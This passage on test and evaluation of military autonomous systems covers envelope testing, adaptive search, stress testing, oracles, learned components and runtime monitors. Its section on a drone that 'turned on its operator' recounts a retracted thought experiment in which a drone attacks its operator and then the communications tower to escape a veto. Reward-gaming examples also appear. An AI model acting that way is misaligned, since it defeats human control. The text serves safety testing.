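The truck should do its job inside the envelope and at its limits. Outside it, the army may accept a safe response instead, such as halting at the foot of a slope that is too steep. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires testing across the whole envelope, which it calls the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. Neither the truck's specification nor the 120 runs on its obstacle rule covered such inputs.

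The last column of the table is easy to overlook. The truck can measure a slope and stop if it is too steep, but it cannot measure the depth of water, so only a route planner with an accurate, recent report of the river can enforce the depth limit. A limit that nobody enforces gives no protection, and one missing from the documents is worse still. When the Watchkeeper crew checked the documents for restrictions on cloud, they found none.

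Teams also have to decide what counts as a safe response. The Ministry of Defence asks them to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning that it keeps working after a failure, when an enemy may push it outside its operating limits. Stopping is usually a reasonable way for a civilian delivery robot to fail safe, but if the truck stops when its radio is jammed, whoever jammed it may take the cargo.

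The Ministry of Defence defines the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance, so testing can change it. An army might want the truck to work in 30 cm of water but approve it for only 20 cm, the deepest water in which test runs succeeded. It could raise the limit after successful tests in deeper water. This gives a project manager an incentive to pay for difficult tests, since each successful series makes the truck more useful.

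Checking that an envelope contains the right factors is much harder than testing within it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call it "very challenging and an open research question". They suggest adding a safety margin around the expected conditions, or having the system alert its operator near the edge, though they note that the edge may be hard to detect.

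American teams may have to look in several places for advice on this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's rules for buying software, using an imaginary AI targeting programme as a case. The rules support testing across operating conditions only when combined with supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The core testing guidance for software lacks some of the AI-specific material a test plan needs.

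JSP 936 is stricter as written than in practice. The Ministry of Defence says it is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are supposed to understand the risk and plan how to comply later. The policy applies only to projects that include AI, so hand-written rules like Watchkeeper's landing logic might fall outside it.

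### Assumptions nobody thinks of

The main weakness of all these methods is that analysts can list only what they can imagine. Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage of STPA that the work has a clear end, when the analysts have examined every control action, but they examine only the control actions in the diagram they drew. A diagram of Global Hawk's termination system made at Edwards would have shown the Edwards range staff, their transmitter and the aircraft, but probably not Nellis, in Nevada. The prompt about commands given when they should not be might still have led someone to ask who else could send the code, but only someone who knew how far a radio signal carries to an aircraft at 60,000 ft would have thought of Nellis.

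Watchkeeper is a more encouraging case. An analyst would quickly have written that pressing the nose down is unsafe in the air, and would then have had to explain how the software could register a landing at the wrong time. Someone who knew that clouds reflect laser beams could have supplied the explanation. Both judgements benefit from hindsight, and neither shows that a real team would have identified the scenario.

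Different prompts can reveal different assumptions. Larwood and colleagues list questions about each point at which a machine passes information to a person, though they do not claim the list is exhaustive. The questions include whether the output is accurate, whether it changes greatly after a small change in input, whether it degrades gracefully near the edge of the envelope, and whether the person will use it as the designer intended. In their example, an air traffic controller who cannot understand an AI system's recommended landing sequences in time may start to ignore them all, or accept them without understanding. The truck's operator could do the same if the truck kept proposing new routes.

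It also helps to ask people who did not design the system. A driver who has crossed the river in spring, a mechanic who cleans the sensors, a sergeant who has unloaded trucks under fire and someone told to play the enemy will each think of things that a programmer would not. They should review the register again after every incident and every change of mission, because its entries go out of date. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an AI system that tested well can fail six months into use as adversaries adapt or its surroundings change.

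If two teams list a project's unwritten assumptions separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 assumptions, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the assumptions, the total is about 60. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches.

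The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to list the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Two teams of engineers with the same training might list nearly the same assumptions and conclude that they had missed almost nothing, even though neither had considered that the river rises when a dam upstream opens its gates. Automated search can try combinations of conditions that neither team listed, but it would also miss the rising river unless someone had included changing water levels in the simulator.

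## Searching for behaviour nobody specified

In an automated search, engineers describe only what can vary, such as where the radio link fails or how heavy the load is. A computer then picks combinations, runs each one in a simulator and flags unusual results, so nobody has to predict the failure.

Suppose the supply truck's testers simulate a 2 km route that crosses the ford. At 3 m/s, the truck stops in the water if its link fails between 32 m before the ford and 8 m into it, which is 2% of the route. If the testers cut the link at 50 random places, they have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing this stretch. Once one run has ended in the water, they can search much faster. If a cut 10 m before the ford strands the truck and a cut 100 m before it does not, the outcome must change somewhere in between, and halving the gap six times locates the change to within 1.5 m. A small change in conditions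 there produces a large change in the result, and engineers call such a place a performance boundary.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Halving works for one factor. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US research centre, built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find performance boundaries when many factors vary at once. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, explain that military ranges can run very few live tests, so the tool has to pick the most informative ones. It works as follows:

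1. Engineers list everything the simulator will vary and the scores they will give each run.
2. The computer runs a first batch of scenarios spread across the possibilities.
3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenarios it has not run.
4. It chooses the next batch where the model predicts a sharp change and where few earlier runs lie nearby, then returns to step 3.
5. When the runs are used up, it groups them by result and pairs each run near a boundary with its closest neighbour that had a different result.
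6. Engineers choose the most useful pairs for live tests.

Step 4 has two conditions because a search that only followed sharp changes would keep sampling the first boundary it found. The 2017 version fitted the model by Gaussian process regression, which gives each prediction a margin of error, but this becomes too slow with many factors and runs. A later version calculates the variance of the results from the completed runs nearest to a candidate scenario. If all ten of the nearest runs succeeded, the variance is zero. If five succeeded and five failed, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible, and the candidate probably lies near a boundary.

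The method needs a simulator that can run the vehicle's software, but it doesn't need access to the code, which helps when a contractor keeps the code secret.

In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) measured the gain on mathematical functions whose boundaries he already knew. With three inputs, the search needed 12,100 samples to cover 90% of the boundaries, while a Sobol sequence, a standard way of spreading samples evenly rather than at random, needed 26,200. With two inputs, the figures were 500 and 1,100.

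He then tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle with 18 varying factors, including the tide, the positions of obstacles and the time allowed for transmitting data. The vehicle had to survey three areas, surface to transmit, and return to a recovery point without entering forbidden areas. He submitted a million runs for each method, of which about 850,000 were valid for the Sobol sequence and 883,000 for the search. The search took 20% fewer samples than the Sobol sequence on the most common type of boundary and at least 50% more on each of the others. The two runs in each pair were also 4% to 8% closer together, which makes it easier to tell what caused the change.

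With 18 factors, the gain is useful but modest, and nobody knows how many boundaries both methods missed. APL also wrote the vehicle's decision software and deliberately made it mediocre to get a good mix of successes and failures. A mature vehicle that fails once in 100,000 runs would give the search far fewer failures to work from.

One pair shows the kind of surprise the method can reveal. In both runs, barriers blocked the vehicle's way and it eventually left to transmit its data. In the run with the shorter transmission window, it left earlier, which saved enough fuel to finish the surveys. But it then got stuck on the way home, and as its fuel ran low it crossed a forbidden area to reach the recovery point. The designers had intended a critically low battery to override the ban on forbidden areas, but they would have had difficulty predicting that a shorter transmission window could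 trigger that override.

### Sea trials at Keyport

In November 2017, APL tested the results at the US Navy's Keyport range with an Iver2, an underwater vehicle about 1.5 m long. The team had generated 150,000 scenarios that varied 13 factors, and 123,000 of them ran successfully in simulation, but the range allowed only 24 runs in the water. Mullins chose five pairs of scenarios. He first simulated 2,000 slight variations of each scenario and found that several lay close to boundaries the main search had missed.

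| What the pair tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle gives up a waypoint beside a forbidden area | Entered the forbidden area, as in the simulator |
| How close a forbidden area must be before it gives up a waypoint | Decided as predicted, then followed a different route |
| How the transmission window affects the number of surveys | Both scenarios gave the same result until testers changed the window |
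| Whether it resumes surveying after transmitting | Both gave the same result until testers reduced the battery level, and it then went home earlier than predicted |
| Whether it transmits before surveying | Matched the simulator, but bad weather allowed only one run of each scenario |

The simulator's tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's real speed differed from its simulated speed. These errors moved the boundaries, so testers had to adjust two of the pairs. The predicted decisions still occurred, which suggests the simulator was better at predicting what the vehicle might do than exactly when it would do it.

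The trial did not test perception. The testers could not put large obstacles in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar to detect them, so it used a simulated sensor to avoid simulated obstacles. Mullins also chose pairs partly because he expected he could reproduce them. He left out intermittent software faults because confirming them would have taken more runs than he had. Such faults could matter a great deal to a navy, and this selection method is likely to postpone testing for them.

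Irregular results also make the search harder. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran one simulated scenario three times with realistic navigation errors. The vehicle completed the mission and met the safety rules in one run, only completed the mission in another, and only met the safety rules in the third. As such errors grow, the boundaries between outcomes widen until almost the whole test space looks like a boundary, and the search does no better than evenly spread samples. Mullins and his co-authors got clearer results by grouping runs by continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of pass or fail. Pass or fail can separate runs in which the vehicle made the same decision, such as when it misses a forbidden area by a metre in one run and clips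 it in another.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search can also look for the most likely way to reach one kind of failure, a method called adaptive stress testing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

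Likelihood matters because almost any vehicle will crash if the traffic around it behaves badly enough. The method treats the search as a game. At each time step, an algorithm chooses disturbances, such as how each pilot turns or climbs, and after each simulated encounter it receives a reward:

reward = B − m + Σ log p(xₜ)

B is a bonus for causing a failure. If there was no failure, B is zero and m is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so closer misses score higher. The last term adds the logarithm of the probability density of each disturbance xₜ, according to a statistical model of real flying. An encounter that needs three independent one-in-ten events scores 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 on this term, while one that needs a single one-in-a-hundred event scores −4.6. The algorithm therefore favours the single event, which is ten times as likely.

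Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18. For the other 82, nobody can tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it. The encounters began with aircraft likely to come into conflict, and the algorithm then chose the pilots' movements to make a near collision more likely, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. In large sets of ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, the system it was to replace.

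The informative near collisions included several in which the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to the first warning. In one of these, a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. Other near collisions were far-fetched. In one, an aircraft turned unusually hard while the other descended fast, which the researchers considered very unlikely in practice. Yet the statistical model gave that encounter a probability density about 12 times as high as the altitude-crossing one. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the encounters differed in duration, but they show that the "most likely" near collisions are the most likely according to the model, not necessarily in practice.

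Adaptive stress testing suits a team that already knows which disaster to look for. It would not have reported a plane that reached its destination by an odd route. The method has since spread beyond aircraft, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' control systems.

### Random conditions, malformed inputs and human opponents

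Domain randomisation is simpler. Roboticists first used it in training, changing a simulator's lighting, textures, friction and weights at random so that a robot would not learn to depend on any one setting. Testers can do the same to check whether the truck depends on something nobody thought important, such as the colour of the road. The method needs no model of performance and is easy to run on many computers at once. But it samples conditions evenly, so it tends to miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of them. If a failure needs conditions that make up one ten-thousandth of the possibilities, 3,000 random runs have only a 26% chance of triggering it.

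Fuzzing feeds software many random, damaged or slightly altered inputs until it fails. Many fuzzers keep any input that causes a new part of the code to run, then alter it to make more inputs. A fuzzer might send the truck's software negative distances, duplicate radio messages or clock times that run backwards. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applies fuzzing to state changes in small drones. A fault in the truck's state changes might appear only if the link returned just as the truck began to halt.

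A failure in February 2007 suggests why strange inputs are worth trying. Six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications when they reached the international date line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, attributes this to code that could not handle the sudden jump in time. A fuzzer that altered dates and positions might well have caused the same failure in a bench test. It would not have detected the truck halting in a river, because the truck's software would still have been running normally.

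In free play, human opponents choose their own tactics instead of following a script. The army might give a dozen soldiers three days, a small budget and instructions to stop the truck or steal its cargo. They may try a cardboard box, a false road sign, or a jammer that cuts the link for nine seconds at a time. Harel and colleagues expect people to explore the weaknesses of autonomous systems systematically, and free play lets friendly people do so first. Unlike a random search, soldiers can exploit the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. But they produce few runs, each one different, and are unlikely to discover that the truck misreads its sensor at one particular temperature. Safety rules also stop them from trying things an enemy would.

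Researchers who test self-driving cars have automated part of the opponent's role. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes real and virtual traffic, in which the surrounding vehicles become more aggressive when the car under test is coping well. Testers can repeat the contest thousands of times, but the surrounding vehicles can make only the moves their programmers have given them.

### Who decides that a surprise is wrong

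Suppose the simulated truck meets a herd of goats, leaves the road, crosses a field and delivers the water on time. Neither rule covers this. The infantry and the officer who has to pay the farmer may disagree about whether the truck should have done it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, because the tester has observed a behaviour but has no test oracle, meaning no way to determine whether the behaviour is right.

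The search methods have this problem too, since somebody has to define the scores. Mullins and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that goes home without finishing its mission. A collision is plainly a failure, but an engineer has to judge whether turning back was sensible. They also admit that experts have to decide what to measure. Unexpected behaviour can even be welcome. Wood cites a proposal from Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College to put a robotic system in a situation it is badly equipped for and let it explore new ways of fighting.

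Hazard limits settle the easiest cases. With an STPA constraint such as "the truck must not stand where a river can reach it", a computer can check every run, even if the specification doesn't mention rivers. The limit of 500 ft and 100 ft did this for ACAS X. Hazard limits don't catch harms missing from the list, so a run that harmed the goats or the farmer's field would pass.

A metamorphic relation gives testers a check even when they don't know the right answer. It states how the output should change, or stay the same, after a known change to the input. For the truck, testers might require that:

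- an extra object far behind the truck does not change its path
- a taller box does not make the truck stop later
- heavier rain does not make the truck drive faster.

Each test needs two runs. If the truck stops 5 m from a 35 cm box and 2 m from a 60 cm box, something is probably wrong, even if nobody has specified the correct distance. For Watchkeeper, testers could have required that a layer of cloud below the aircraft not affect whether the software registers a landing. Two simulated approaches, one with cloud and one without, would have broken that relation, though the relation is easier to think of after the crash.

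A natural relation is that a vehicle that passes a hard test should also pass an easier version of it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that autopilots generally do not satisfy this relation, and its experiments found violations in eight of them. Testers therefore cannot try only the worst conditions and assume the milder ones are safe.

Relations can be wrong too. A truck should behave the same way in a mirror image of an empty field, but not in a mirror image of a road where everyone drives on the right. And a truck that never moves satisfies all three relations in the list above.

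An earlier version of the system can serve as another partial oracle. Lee and colleagues extended their method to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS does not. The army could likewise compare the truck's new software with its old software. This would show what an update has made worse, but would miss anything both versions do badly. Engineers can also turn vague rules into scores. Johns Hopkins APL has been developing a tool that scores uncrewed boats against the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

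People have to judge the remaining cases. A driver, a sergeant and a safety engineer could each watch a recording of the goats and separately mark the behaviour as harmful, acceptable or unclear. Disagreement between them would show that the army has not decided what behaviour it wants.

### When to stop searching

Suppose the testers run the truck 200 times in randomly chosen conditions and sort what it did into kinds:

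| What the truck did | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Delivered normally | 150 |
| Drove around tall grass | 31 |
| Stopped for its own dust | 12 |
| Waited behind a parked car until someone intervened | 4 |
| Reversed the whole length of a bridge | 1 |
| Followed a civilian lorry off the route | 1 |
| Parked on a railway crossing | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, gives the chance that the next run will show a new kind of behaviour:

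P(new kind) ≈ f₁/N

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the number of runs. For the truck, f₁/N is 3/200, or 1.5%. The formula works because, if we put the same 200 runs in random order, the last run would show a new kind only if it was one of the three whose kind appeared once. The chance of that is 3 in 200.

Testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop. Suppose each live run costs $2,000, one new kind of behaviour in ten would be serious, and finding a serious one before the truck enters service saves $2 million on average. With the estimate at 1.5%, the next run is worth 0.015 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $3,000, so the testers should continue. They should stop when the estimate falls below 1%, because a run would then be worth less than it costs. If only one kind of behaviour had appeared exactly once in 600 runs, the estimate would be about 0.17% and the next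 run would be worth about $330.

An estimate based on three rare events could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which isn't credible. The result also depends on how finely the testers sort behaviour. If they counted reversing off a bridge and reversing down a lane as different kinds, they would have more rare kinds and a higher estimate, so they should decide on the categories before they start.

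The formula assumes that testers draw each run independently from the same set of conditions. RAPT and adaptive stress testing break this assumption because they choose new runs based on earlier ones, so a team using them needs a separate random sample for the estimate. Free play also breaks it, because soldiers learn from one run to the next. A low estimate is a reason to stop that search, but other searches may still be needed. If the simulator contains no children, even a million runs won't show how the software behaves around them, and the team would do better to spend its next $2,000 on adding children to the simulator.

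### Dividing a fixed number of trials

Suppose the army can afford 400 live runs. If it used 300 for conformance and all were clean, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below about 1%. With 200 clean runs the bound would be 1.5%, and the army would have 100 more runs for discovery. Unless the contract requires the tighter figure, the exchange is probably worthwhile for a new vehicle, about which people know little. The army might divide the runs as follows:

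| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Discovery in randomly chosen conditions | 40 |
| Discovery on both sides of 15 boundaries from the simulator, twice each | 60 |
| Discovery in free play | 80 |
| Conformance | 200 |
| Reserve for repeats | 20 |

The army can use the first 40 runs to check the split between conformance and discovery. If four kinds of behaviour have each appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next run produces a new kind is about 10%, and the army could move another 40 runs from conformance to discovery. That would loosen the conformance bound from 1.5% to 1.9%. If at most one kind has appeared exactly once, the estimated chance is 2.5% or less, and the army could shorten the search.

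Free play should come before the conformance runs. If it reveals a serious problem on the last day, engineers will change the software, and the 200 clean runs will apply to a version that no longer exists. A manager who schedules the payment tests first therefore has reason to hope that the search finds nothing. Observers can also discover problems during the conformance runs if they record everything odd the truck does, as well as whether it stopped.

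The team can do more searching in a simulator, because each run uses few resources. It can repeat every conformance test overnight and still have most of its computing time left for searching. The main limit is then the number of people available to look at the results.

### The drone that turned on its operator

On 1 June 2023, the *Guardian* reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The account came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In his story, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, but a human operator could forbid an attack, so the drone attacked the operator. When its trainers taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

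The Air Force said it had never run such a simulation. Hamilton then corrected himself and said he had been describing a thought experiment, which he still considered plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, argues that if it had been true, the test would have worked. The drone would have failed its review, the engineers would have learned why, and nobody would have been hurt. He argues that if every alarming result leads to calls for cancellation, developers will report fewer problems even though their systems have no fewer. In the F-22 case, a manufacturer under such pressure could have kept quiet and avoided the date line until a war required someone to cross it.

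This argument is sound, but finding the behaviour helps only if the engineers then repair its cause. In Hamilton's story, they forbade one attack and the drone switched to another, because it still earned points for destroying targets and none for obeying. A team that fixed each attack separately could have reported two successes and still had a dangerous drone.

The story also shows how much the test depends on the simulator. Anyone would recognise the attack on the operator as wrong, even without a written requirement. But a simulator built to measure how many radars the drone destroys might not have included the operator as something the drone could hit, and the test would then have recorded an excellent score.

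### False alarms, long lists and far-fetched cases

A contractor may blame the simulator rather than the truck for a surprising result, and will sometimes be right, as Keyport's useless tide data showed. Testers can check by repeating the run with slightly different friction, sensor noise and timing, or by using a second simulator. If the truck parks on the railway crossing only when the friction is exactly 0.71, the cause may well be the simulator. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes a search tool for automated driving that combines several simulators to reduce this problem. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) sets out a sequence from pure simulation to the real electronics, then controlled flights, then the field. Behaviour that recurs at each stage is harder to dismiss as a simulator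 fault.

The opposite error, in which the simulator misses a failure that would happen in the field, is more dangerous because it leaves no strange result to investigate. Some live runs should therefore use conditions in which the simulator predicts no trouble.

Another complaint is that a search never runs out of findings. In the Keyport simulations, 57% of the completed scenarios, about 70,000, broke a safety rule. No engineer could study them all, but most were variations on a few behaviours, and Mullins used the grouping step to reduce them to five pairs. Automation can also make findings accumulate faster. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes software that proposes possible logic flaws in open-source drone autopilots and writes a simulator test for each. It produced a valid test for 36 of 50 sampled proposals at the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. Somebody still has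 to run the tests and judge the results to find out whether the flaws are real. Testers can keep the work manageable by reviewing one example of each kind of failure, starting with those that could kill someone.

Engineers also object that many findings would never happen, like the hard turn and fast descent in the ACAS X tests. They can restrict the search to the operating envelope. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) explains how to fix some conditions, such as a motorway speed of 90 km/h, while the search varies the rest. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) includes one method that changes the behaviour of other vehicles only slightly and another that adds hidden vehicles to recorded traffic. Both keep the scenarios close to ordinary driving.

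For a military system, however, testers should not discard a far-fetched case that an enemy could easily arrange. Search tools could help find such cases if engineers scored each run by how badly jamming or false GPS signals disrupted the mission. The 2026 white paper describes the search method as transferable to such conditions, but lists testing against jamming, spoofing and blocked sensors as future work.

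## Learned components, AI agents and limits enforced in use

Random trials and search tools need only a system's inputs and outputs, so testers can use them on learned software as well as on hand-written rules. But it is harder to say what the engineers asked learned software to do. Suppose the truck keeps stopping for tall grass, so its contractor replaces the height rule with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. The network uses camera images to label whatever is ahead as rock or grass. Engineers wrote the training program, but its code does not describe what a rock looks like.

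### What training data and rewards specify

The network learns from 40,000 photographs labelled by people, and these labels define much of the behaviour that a specification would otherwise define. If the labellers mark a soldier lying in long grass as "grass", the network may learn to drive over him, and a tester will not find that decision in the written specification. Testers therefore need the photographs and the labelling instructions. Even with both, they cannot work out how the network will label a new photograph, whereas a programmer can trace how a written rule will treat a 35 cm box.

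The wording of the specification also affects what counts as a bug. If it still requires the truck to stop for rocks taller than 30 cm, a network that mislabels such a rock as grass violates it. If it instead requires 98% correct labels on a set of test photographs, the same mistake may fall within the 2% of errors allowed.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labels. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives points, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most. The truck might earn 100 points for a delivery, lose 1 point for each minute on the road, and lose 1,000 points for hitting someone. It would then gain points on average by taking a short cut that saves ten minutes, as long as the short cut adds less than a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of hitting someone. Nobody in the army would write that trade-off between time and safety into a specification.

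A much larger penalty causes a different problem. At 1,000,000 points, the short cut is worth taking only if it adds less than a one in 100,000 chance of hitting someone. But an hour-long delivery earns only 40 points after the time penalty, and if the truck has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting someone on each trip, the expected penalty is 100 points. The software therefore scores highest by never leaving the depot. Designers can search for a penalty in between, or take the most important limits out of the reward and enforce them separately.

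### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks trained on the same photographs can reach the same score in different ways. If all the rocks in the photographs are grey and all the grass is green, one network may learn to recognise rocks by outline and the other by colour. Both could correctly label 980 of 1,000 photographs kept out of training. But in a wet valley where moss covers 30% of the rocks, a truck using the first network would still stop for the mossy rocks, while a truck using the second would drive at them. Testing on another 100,000 photographs from the original collection would not reveal this difference, because colour and outline lead to the same label in all of them.

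*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on data held back from training. The paper shows that such models can behave very differently in use, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics. It distinguishes underspecification from the better-known problem of a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. A model that works well in use may be among the candidates, but the test scores don't distinguish it from the others.

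This also makes retraining risky. If the contractor retrains the network every month from a new random starting point, May's version could rely on outline and June's on colour, with no change in the score. Field trials of May's version would then be weak evidence about June's.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models under a constraint that forced each to work differently, so that the models picked up features that ordinary training ignores. Combining these features produced a model that did better in new conditions. They also concluded that, without additional assumptions, scores from familiar conditions cannot identify the model that will hold up in unfamiliar ones. For the truck, one such assumption is that outline identifies a rock and colour does not. This assumption belongs in the assumption register, and testers can check it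 by photographing mossy rocks.

Medical researchers are still working on this. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses a prostate cancer risk model to study what happens when models violate requirements that doctors would expect them to meet, and how building in doctors' experience affects models with different degrees of underspecification. The equivalent for the truck would be to enforce a metamorphic relation during training, for example, that making an object taller never makes the network less likely to signal a stop. The truck's network could have the same weakness because it too learns from a limited set of examples, though these papers do not test weapons or military vehicles.

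### AI pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested learned software on a full-size fighter. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 rebuilt to imitate other aircraft, and its computers can pass an AI pilot's commands to the flight controls. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2023), says developers uploaded AI software to the aircraft in early December 2022 for the Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023 the AI pilots flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. The programme's manager would not say who won, because the results are classified.

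Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives some of the targets one contractor worked to. Its AI pilot had to score a kill in more than 90% of fights when attacking and be killed in fewer than 10% when defending. Other measures covered smoothness of control and accuracy of aim. The criteria for breaking off a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft and a minimum separation of 1,000 ft.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. A real aircraft might not have survived the winning manoeuvres, so these early victories are hard to interpret. The team added the rule before the live flights. Warrior Maven describes a similar gap in the programme's computerised dogfights, where AI agents won five out of five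 against human pilots before anyone had trained them to follow combat training rules.

In early test flights, pilots also noticed that Shield AI's software closed in too aggressively before firing its gun. A training objective based on kills does little to discourage this. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures.

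The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with the software reprogrammed almost daily and more than 100,000 lines of code changed, or about 4,800 per flight. Edwards Air Force Base calls the changes flight-critical. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. They could hardly have repeated a full set of acceptance tests each time.

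They relied instead on "safety trips", a system from the late 1990s that the team left unchanged when it installed the AI. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that every flight test with the AI had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips let a team update its AI pilots and fly them again within hours.

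The Air Force reported no violations of its training rules, and the pilots on board never had to take over from the AI. This is good evidence that a team can safely experiment with unproven software when it has a trusted system and a trained pilot as backup. It is much weaker evidence of how safe the software would be alone. Even if the software had stayed the same throughout, 21 flights without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that violations occur on no more than about 13% of flights. A count of safety trips would be more informative, because each trip means the aircraft came close to a limit.

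The conditions were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Later tests have begun to add real sensors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights, in which an infrared sensor gave the AI targeting information in real time. The Aviationist (2026) reports more than 100 test points for software that evades missiles. Lockheed Martin, which developed this software, claims that it transferred well from simulation to flight.

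In 2024 the commandant of the test pilot school said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned software for flight-critical systems. An air force that wants to use such software therefore has a strong reason to certify the limits placed on it instead.

### Monitor, limit, switch and fallback

The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance, in which a simpler, separately checked monitor watches the autonomous software in use and takes over when the software reaches a limit. The F-16's ground collision system works in a similar way with human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if that path would hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

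A version for the truck could be small enough for engineers to check by proof, however large the network it supervises. It would have four parts:

| Part | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the distance to the nearest object with the truck's stopping distance, ten times a second | The range sensor detects the object |
| Limit | Triggers when the two distances are equal | The brakes slow the truck by at least 5 m/s every second |
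| Switch | Disconnects the network from the engine and brakes | The network has no other route to them |
| Fallback | Brakes to a halt | A halted truck is safe |

At 10 m/s the monitor does not intervene until an object is 15 m away, so on wet clay the truck would hit the object at nearly 8 m/s. If the engineers set the limit for clay instead and the sensor has a range of 20 m, the truck could never exceed 8 m/s, even on a dry road. If the truck met an object in the ford, the fallback would leave it standing in the river, just as the link-loss rule did. Each part of the monitor is therefore a specification with its own domain assumptions. If the monitor shares a sensor with the network, dust on that sensor can stop both from detecting objects.

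A sudden switch can also interrupt a mission unnecessarily. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that takes control gradually. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a limit, and a backup manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to safe flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and calculates

m = min { h_b(x_T), smallest h(x_θ) for θ from 0 to T }

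Here x_θ is the predicted state of the aircraft θ seconds into the manoeuvre, h is the remaining margin before the limit, and h_b is zero or more once the aircraft has reached a state it can safely maintain. If m is at least zero, the aircraft can still escape. For example, if a diving aircraft is 1,000 ft above its minimum altitude and needs 700 ft to level off, its smallest predicted margin is 300 ft, so the pilot can continue. As m approaches zero, the system mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

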